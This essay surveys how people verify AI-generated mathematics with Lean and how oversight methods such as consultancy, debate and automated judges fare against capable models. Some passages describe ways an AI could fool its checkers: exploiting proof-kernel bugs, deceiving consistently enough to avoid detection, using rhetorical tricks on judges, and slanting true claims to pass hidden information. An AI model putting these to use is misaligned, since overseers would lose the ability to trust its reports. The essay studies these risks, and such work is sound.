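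The exponential-time hypothesis was refuted three weeks later. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether n variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis held that even for the best method, the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports an OpenAI algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n). As a fraction of n, this approaches zero, but it is small only for astronomically large problems. With a million variables and base-2 logarithms, the fraction is still about 0.97, ignoring the constant factor.

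Fortnow explains that researchers studied the hypothesis because so many other results followed from it. For example, it implied that there was no quick way to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network. An assumption comes to feel secure when so many results depend on it. But a paper that assumes the hypothesis does not test it, so the hypothesis had a much weaker record behind it than Moore's belief in his pencil did.

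The Riemann hypothesis turned out as expected. It says that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, a formula, lie on a single line. These zeros (the inputs that make the formula equal zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann called the hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, and computers have since checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved it, along with a more general version.

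Mathematicians had found it hard to believe that anybody would prove the Riemann hypothesis soon. In October OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which places the zeros within 3/8 of the critical line. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said that no one had ever imagined proving something so strong without also proving the full hypothesis.

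A mathematical result can be implausible in two ways. Specialists may doubt the statement itself, as they did with 3SUM, or they may believe the statement but doubt the argument for it, as they would have with the Riemann hypothesis because so many earlier attempts had failed. The second kind of doubt is useful, but it comes from the record of past attempts rather than from the conclusion. G. H. Hardy once told colleagues in a message that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a highly plausible conclusion, when he had no proof. He feared that his ship would sink and wanted the world to think a proof had gone down with him.

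### What convinced the specialists

Fortnow accepted the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis within days. He wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". His post mentions several things that could justify that assumption. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a computer proof checker, though the Lean version established a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Anthropic then released its own proof, and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler ones. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study its argument, including the two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

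Evidence from two companies' models and two human authors is stronger than evidence from a thousand runs of one model, but these sources are not fully independent, because O'Donnell and Kintali were following up the AI result. People had also understood only part of that result. The page for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a label saying that humans understand "some parts" of the text.

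Confidence in the May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture depended more on human testimony. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's announcement that its model had disproved this included statements from mathematicians who had seen the argument early and checked it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that he knew many of these people and trusted a few of them.

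Mathematicians rebuilt the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of functions related to zeta that would make primes behave very strangely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, numerical checks had made these zeros seem unlikely, but the number theorist Andrew Granville and others had spent decades trying to rule them out. After OpenAI's proof appeared in October, other people posted ever simpler versions, including a three-page one by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main idea, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. This checks the reasoning thoroughly, because a step that doesn't work is likely to stop him.

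Kerr's method also avoids relying on the papers themselves, which can be hard to understand. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI had solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Editors usually have good reason to treat bad writing as a warning, since people who cannot explain a proof often do not have one. But a model's writing may be a much poorer guide to whether its proof is correct.

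### A sign error in three papers

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers it had released the day before because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code.

One of the withdrawn papers claimed that geometric objects called Weil classes are algebraic on a family of eight-dimensional spaces. The Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry, predicts this. A specialist checking the conclusion would have found nothing wrong with it, and it may still be true. The paper resembles the Plymouth syllogism about addictive things, in which an invalid argument led to a believable conclusion.

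OpenAI published an explanation of the gap with each withdrawn paper, and a spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians and withdraws papers it cannot repair. It isn't clear whether an outside reader or someone at OpenAI first spotted the wrong sign. That person probably followed the argument, or had a model follow it, because a wrong sign in the middle of a proof can't be seen in the statement of the theorem.

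OpenAI revised another 14 papers at the same time. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. Altogether, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 papers (2.4%) within days. Like the auditors' figures, this count covers only the faults that somebody found.

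One error spread to three papers, which shows a risk of large releases. OpenAI's 62-page solution to another famous question, whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. If either result were wrong, a reader could check all 62 pages correctly and still accept a false theorem.

Lean code protects against errors, but the withdrawals are hardly evidence of that. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single random error had a 55% chance of starting in one of them. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust it.

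### How Lean checks a proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he says this took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Models have since made formal proofs much faster to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

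A formal proof is one checked down to the basic rules of logic, in practice by a computer. The theorem that the sum of two even integers is even gives a simple example of how Lean does this.

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language. Lean needs a definition of "even", which usually comes from mathlib, a shared library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. There, an integer is even if it equals r + r for some integer r.
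2. The author writes the proof. If m = r + r and n = s + s, then m + n = (r + s) + (r + s), which has the required form. The author can write this as a few short commands, called tactics, and leave Lean to work out the details.
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof. This includes steps a person would skip, such as the rule that allows the four terms to change places.
4. A core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It then accepts or rejects the proof.

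If the author had written (r − s) + (r − s) in the second step, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because that does not equal m + n unless s is zero. A person might easily miss the wrong sign because they already know that the sum of two even numbers is even. The kernel applies the same check whether or not a statement is believable.

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type, much as a spreadsheet cell may hold a date or a sum of money. A statement is itself a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, so checking a proof means confirming that the object has the claimed type. Hales points out that type theory also blocks paradoxes such as Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves, because writing down such a set is a syntax error.

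### What a reader still has to confirm

Buzzard has for years encouraged mathematicians to use Lean, yet in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) he warns that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone can rely on it. By 12 November, nobody had systematically applied those tests to OpenAI's release. He has no reason to think the papers would fail them.

The most important test is whether the statement in Lean matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says no whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks right, but in Lean the whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

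The mistake in this example would come to light, because it makes the statement too strong to be true, and nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof still goes through. If the author accidentally adds the condition that a is greater than b and b is greater than a, no numbers satisfy it, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean will accept a very short proof. Readers should therefore look especially for extra conditions and for definitions that are too narrow.

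The work this takes varies greatly. The formal statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room to rig it. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because mathlib does not yet contain the concepts it uses.

Buzzard's most awkward example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the groups on the list were defined incorrectly, the real group would be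 missing, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. This reasoning assumes the classification is true, so it is a conclusion check, and a fairly good one. It would still miss a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who sees a famous conjecture next to a link to Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

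The next test is to run the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends isolating such code from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files.

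A proof can also compile without being complete. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the gaps to look for. An author can add a new axiom, which means assuming something instead of proving it, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will let later theorems use the unproved result. Some tactics also rely on a larger program outside the kernel for part of the checking. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which should normally be no more than the three that mathlib itself relies on.

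Finally, Lean's kernel could have a bug. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, but sees no sign that this has happened. When the Riemann proof appeared with 17.4 million lines of Lean, he bet that it would stand, partly because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had.

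### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean mechanises the skeptic, but Friedman thinks mathematicians also need to question their own intuitions, which a certificate cannot do for them. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail and come to understand why it is impossible.

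One reply is that mathematicians have always depended on authority. A few weeks before Friedman's essay, Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalled David Hilbert's strict definition of proof, about a century old, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. As far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has submitted an article that meets this definition. He calls the idea that published mathematics is absolutely certain a convenient lie. A mathematician who uses a theorem from another field usually trusts its author, the referees and the people who have used it since.

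Friedman could accept all this and still prefer human authorities, but they have clear disadvantages in deciding whether a result is correct. Referees get tired and prefer some conclusions to others. Mahoney's referees mostly missed the impossible sample when they liked the paper's results. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the kernel and get the same answer. Friedman's argument is much stronger on understanding, and Aaronson agrees with him there. Mathematicians will not be satisfied with 17 million lines until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which Aaronson expects to take years.

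Lean does not check that the formal statement has the meaning given in the paper, and this is where the appeal to authority is hardest to avoid. Very few people will read 5,600 lines of definitions, so everyone else has to take somebody's word for it.

### How often AI results contradict expectation

The refutations of 2026 got a lot of attention, which makes it easy to overestimate how often AI results contradict what experts believe. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) classified AI's mathematical advances as either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, so it usually contradicts what somebody expected.

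Counterexamples seem to be a minority. In a later count, Leech and colleagues found 78 among the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, or 21%. They describe most of the results as general proofs, which prove or disprove a claim about every case.

A fifth would still be a very high false-alarm rate. Suppose a specialist finds every counterexample implausible and every other correct result plausible, so that h is 0.20, and also flags every wrong result, which no real overseer does. If the system is right 95% of the time, only 21% of the flagged results are wrong. Vetoing them all would reject nearly four correct results for every error caught. A flagged result would probably be wrong only if the system was wrong more than one time in six.

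The share of counterexamples is a rough estimate of h. It could be too high, because some counterexamples refute conjectures that few people believed, or too low, because the count might leave out the new 3SUM method, an algorithm that overturned a standard assumption. These are also all open research problems, where surprises are probably more common than in everyday work such as checking a calculation. And the figure reflects what specialists believed before the autumn, so similar results may surprise them less now.

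Some of the most surprising conclusions came from known techniques. The 3SUM algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, was stunned to find that OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems used a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with another. An expert who rejected such results because of their conclusions would never have read the steps, some of which they might have recognised.

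## Human overseers who know less than the model

The mathematicians who judged the results of 2026 knew their fields, and most could check a proof or find someone who could. A person who asks an AI system about surgery or contract law often can't check the answer or find someone who can. They may still catch errors if they have their own information to compare it with.

### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

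In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which hotline reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a computer model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, using administrative records to predict whether the authorities will place a child outside the home or receive another report. If the score for placement risk is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

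Some of the early scores were wrong because a glitch made the database return zeros in place of real values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this accident to study what screeners do when a score is wrong, since deliberately giving them false scores in real abuse cases would be unethical. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They followed 66% of all the mandatory labels they saw, and 57% of those the glitch produced by mistake.

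Their choices seem to have been good. When social workers visited the families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the rest.

Besides seeing the score, the screeners knew what the caller had reported and could open the administrative records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably explain much of the result, though a retrospective study can't separate their effects. Screeners who trained with the tool from the start might do worse.

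The screeners may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. They only needed to form their own view from the call and the records, and sometimes give it more weight than the score. This was a conclusion check, but one based on evidence about the particular family. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores, so the screeners had no argument from it that might have changed their minds.

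### Four questions and a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew very little about the questions they were asked. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before getting any help, participants chose the right answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

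Each participant gave a probability for each answer, chatted with a language model about the question, and then gave new probabilities. They could not look anything up. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to question it, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, which is far weaker than current models. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

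After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time. If they had accepted the model's direct answer every time, they would have been right 75% of the time.

A rough count of their decisions shows why. The model was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have missed the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had it. They therefore rejected about 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. This puts d/h at about 2, below the 3 required for a veto at 75% accuracy. The participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but not enough to justify overruling the model as often as they did.

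Recchia and colleagues also measured how far participants' beliefs moved, using log-odds. The log-odds of an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is right to the probability that it is wrong. On average, participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began undecided, at log-odds of 0, and moved by these amounts would then give the model's answer a probability of 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

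The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which people were right and the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer this time. Another 12 came from causes such as slips, guesses and prior knowledge. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Participants therefore caught about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work well on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

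Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it made them more cautious. They moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the other participants. When the model was wrong, they were right more often than the others.

The researchers had not planned that last comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated, but it fits earlier research in which considering the opposite conclusion made people less biased. However, these participants' caution made the probabilities they gave less accurate overall, because the model was usually right and trusting it more usually improved accuracy.

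### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study typically spent seven minutes with a chatbot on each question, which left little time to find an error. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. The questions covered much the same subjects, and the model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, was again right 75% of the time.

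Participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's written answer, another after reading it, and a third after their research. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had suggested they look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so the list made no clear difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

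The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. The same happened in a later group of participants who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right, so a lack of incentive is not a good explanation.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. It asked which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both began with the same words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa* for "cry". GPT-4's answer explained the opening words as well as the two verbs. Someone who looked up the word for "funeral" would find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly and might trust the answer more, even though the word appears in both sentences and can't help decide between them. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants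 became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not the answer depended on that claim.

People often check reasoning by sampling a few of its statements, which can miss the error. If a wrong answer contains nine true statements and one false one, a reviewer who checks three of the ten at random has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong, and will probably come away more confident than before. The reviewer would do better to ask which statement would change the answer if it were false, and check that one.

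Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the questions without AI help. They averaged 73% correct, about the same as the other participants, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But it is what we would expect if reading the answer first pulls people towards the model's accuracy, which would raise weak researchers' scores and lower those of strong ones.

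Hiding the answer might not solve the problem. An overseer who believes a model is very capable may guess what it would conclude and favour that conclusion. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being safe. The assessor already knows what the model will claim, and their employer may hope the claim is true.

### What people knew that the model didn't

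An earlier experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had a more encouraging result. It used sandwiching, which tests oversight on tasks where a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts, or an existing answer key, are used only to mark the results.

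Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could chat with a language model that Anthropic trained more than four years ago.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
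| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, people with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone. The experiment had only five people per task, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each because those two did better alone than the model did. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, which overseers of real work seldom see. The researchers did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

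Participants thought cross-examining the model had helped them, but when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A second set of data from the same researchers showed a larger gap, 3.6 compared with 5.8.

This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the improvement: people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. It doesn't mean that questioning the model did harm, since people probably asked more about the questions they found hard.

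An overseer can improve on both their own score and the model's without evaluating any arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. If they guess the other 60, they will get about 55 right in total. A model gets 60% right, with its errors spread evenly over the questions. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 40 plus 36, or 76 right. These figures are made up, but they are close to the real ones for the exam questions.

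If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy gets 97 out of 100 right, a gain of only two. If the model also gets right everything the person knows, the gain disappears. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the result, but any contribution from it will shrink as models learn more.

In the reading task, by contrast, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy, and participants had the story in front of them. One participant found that the most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then look for it in the text. This person didn't need to know more than the model, because they only had to check a quotation.

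### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have tried to arrange conversations so that overseers find such things more often. The simplest arrangement, called consultancy, has one model argue for an answer:

1. The researchers assign the model, or consultant, one of two possible answers. The assigned answer is correct half the time.
2. The consultant argues for it.
3. The judge asks questions and the consultant replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
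4. The judge chooses an answer.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers:

1. The researchers assign a different answer to each of two debaters, usually copies of the same model.
2. Each debater writes an opening argument.
3. Both read the exchange so far and write another argument, in which they can attack the other's claims. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the debate and chooses an answer.

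Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In the aquarium example, the reviewers had to find the estimated youth price in a long log. A second model arguing for a different total would have a reason to point out that price, and the reviewers could look it up.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with judges who could not see the text that the questions were about. Judges did better with debate. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, they also agreed more often with stronger consultants, so a better consultant made them less accurate. In debate, a more persuasive model faces an equally persuasive opponent, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. An earlier experiment by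 Michael and colleagues helps explain the difference. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in that experiment made many of their mistakes in consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, covered a wider range of tasks and used language models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Both papers used models from 2024 or earlier.

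Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. The consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time. A real assistant gives its own best answer, so a judge who always trusts an assistant that is right 75% of the time is also right 75% of the time. Researchers call this version open consultancy, and Recchia and colleagues used it. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

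Kenton and colleagues also tested a debate in which the model chooses its own side. Judges did not consistently do better with it than with open consultancy, but they did do better when the model was wrong. People who read both arguments in Recchia's first study showed the same pattern. So hearing the other side may help most with plausible errors, even if overall accuracy barely changes because most answers were already right.

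### Human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate can correct what people already believe. They recruited 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, as the debater and the consultant. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

For example, a participant might think that supersonic aircraft never existed. The researchers would then ask whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. The second answer is wrong, but it looks plausible to anyone with that false belief. Participants chose an answer, read the debate and chose again.

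Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is good evidence that debate can move people toward the right answer. But the debate group began below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved on their first answers, and about two in five of their answers were still wrong after the debate.

Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. Only about a quarter of the judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, but 75% of those were right. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for a closer check, as long as confidence still predicted accuracy after debaters had learned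 to make judges confident.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to influence judges with rhetorical tricks. They had models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate without having read the story. In most debates, one side used a trick, such as technical jargon, unnecessary length, a logical fallacy or repeated emphasis on an early claim. The researchers gave the trick to the side that was right in some debates and to the side that was wrong in others.

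The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. The estimates for the four individual tricks were similar, between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick moved the verdict of at least one of six language models towards the side using it and moved none the other way. A debater who used such tricks without testing them first might gain less, but training a debater to win would in effect test them continually.

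Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

Judges found the cases hard either way. The two figures average 52%, which is close to guessing. This is partly because the researchers deliberately made the wrong conclusion plausible. The false suspect they chose in each story was the innocent character whom earlier readers had suspected most.

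### Getting the judge to a step they can check

In one of Liu's stories, a school's star quarterback disappears before a big game. The false suspect is the quarterback himself, who may have staged his disappearance, and the culprit is his mother, who has locked him in a room at home. She claims she realised he was missing when she found his packed lunch on the kitchen counter. But his friends have already seen the lunch in his locker at school. A judge who asks which suspect seems more likely will probably not choose a worried mother, even though comparing her statement with the contents of the locker would show that it is false.

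Most judges explained their verdicts, and those who referred to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This looks like the difference between checking the reasoning and checking the conclusion. However, the judges chose what to focus on, so those who used physical evidence may have been more careful in general or judged debates where that evidence was clearer. Nobody has shown that telling judges to look for physical evidence would raise their accuracy.

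There is a mathematical version of debate that leaves the judge no choice. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for checking a long computation:

1. One debater reports the computation step by step. Where a step involves chance or human judgement, the debater states how likely each result is.
2. After each step, the other debater can accept the report or object to it.
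3. If the other debater objects, the debate stops and the judge checks only the disputed step. The debater who is right about it wins.
4. If nobody objects, the judge accepts the final result.

In a computation of 10,000 steps, the judge checks at most one, and the verdict does not depend on whether the final result seems believable. The protocol relies on objections from a system that can follow the whole computation, rather than on the overseer's sense that something is wrong. That system can object even when the conclusion looks ordinary.

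Debate requires a judge who can check any single step and an opponent who can find the wrong one. Judges often can't check a step outside mathematics, because the disputed step may be a matter of judgement. For example, a surgeon's expectations could influence their decision about whether a symptom counts as severe. Opponents may also fail to find the wrong step on very hard problems. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues suggest that debaters could come to rely on rules of thumb that they struggle to put into words. An opponent might then suspect that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where.

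In the experiments with human judges, the debaters did not have to narrow their disagreement to one step, and the judges chose between whole conclusions. The studies also provide little evidence of whether judges found the decisive step. *FindTheFlaws* notes that research on oversight has mostly scored whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the actual flaw, but a judge can reject bad work for a bad reason. One of the paper's test sets consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify its errors. A judge who accepts such an argument is scored as correct on the verdict, but may not recognise the same error in the next program.

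Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues point out that honest debaters still choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to present them in. In the protocol above, the judge overturns a report only if it is wrong by more than a set margin, so a debater can slant every report slightly within that margin and still win. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can use these slants to pass the judge information about something the debate was not meant to settle, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent look for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits the problem but makes more work for the judge.

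Their model has no human judges, and it measures how much information gets through, not whether anyone believes it. But a human case is easy to imagine. Suppose two models debate whether a bridge design is safe, with an engineer as the judge. One model makes only true points but illustrates them with failures by the same steel supplier. The engineer reaches the right verdict on the bridge. A month later, the engineer finds a report blaming that supplier for a different fault slightly more plausible than they should, and is less likely to check it.

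## Automated judges that see the answer first

When an organisation has more AI work than its staff can read, it can use an automated judge, a language model that grades or monitors another model's work. The judge can read every step of every solution, and it has no career at stake. But it learned from human-written text, and it usually sees the conclusion along with the argument, and often a reference answer too.

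### Belief bias in language models

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms of the kind that students judged at Plymouth in 1983, and asked ten language models which were valid. For example, the syllogism "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats" is valid even though its conclusion is false.

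Their measure of belief bias, the content effect, compares accuracy (A) on arguments where plausibility points to the right verdict with accuracy on arguments where it points to the wrong one:

content effect = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

A model that ignores plausibility scores 0, and one that judges by plausibility alone scores 1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, when it answered immediately and when it first reasoned in writing.

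| | Accuracy, answering at once | Accuracy, reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 |

The Plymouth students' verdicts convert to scores between 0.39 and 0.65 on the same scale, so the model was less biased than they were even without written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, most of its bias disappeared. Its most common remaining mistake was accepting invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, and it still accepted 13% of them.

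Written reasoning does not always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reasoned step by step and were told to ignore plausibility, but still often reached the believable answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Each layer of a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over the syllogisms a model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, using single statements.

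The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that match exactly and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. For validity and two unrelated concepts, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity in some of the later layers could also flip its verdict on validity, so the overlap affects the model's answers. Pushing the activity away from plausibility cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect to 0.072 without any written reasoning.

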